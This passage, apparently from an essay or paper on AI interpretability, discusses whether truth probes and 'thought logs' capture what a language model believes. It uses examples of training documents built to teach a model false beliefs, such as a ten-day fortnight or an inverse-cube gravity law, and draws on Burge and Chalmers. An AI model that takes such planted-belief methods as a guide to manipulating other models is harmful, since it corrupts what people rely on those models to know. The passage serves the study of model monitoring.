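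These tasks show that something the model learned guides its behaviour. They don't show that this is the state the truth probe detects, because the training could have changed the two separately. A researcher could test for a connection by pushing the activations back along the probe's direction and checking whether the oven program returns to 350.

Even then, it may be unclear what the model believes. Researchers might, for example, use documents to teach a model that a fortnight lasts ten days. The documents would describe hotels that charge a fortnightly rate for ten nights and builders who arrive on a Monday and finish a fortnight later, on the Thursday of the following week. People would write the same documents in a country where "fortnight" meant ten days. We could therefore say either that the researchers gave the model a false belief about fortnights or that they taught it to use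 the word differently.

The cake example is less open to this doubt. If the model merely meant something unusual by "cake", we would also have to reinterpret what it says about safety rules and maintenance budgets. Gravity is like Quine's example of momentum, so a model that applies an inverse cube law to planets seems to have a different theory of gravity rather than a different meaning for the word.

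If Burge is right, two models with identical internals could have different beliefs because they learned "arthritis" from different communities, and no probe of their activations could distinguish those beliefs. Chalmers suggests that a thought log could take facts about the surroundings into account, or could record only the content that depends on what is inside the system, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water".

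The second kind of log would often be enough. If we ask a model to book builders for a fortnight, we mainly want to know how many days it will book.
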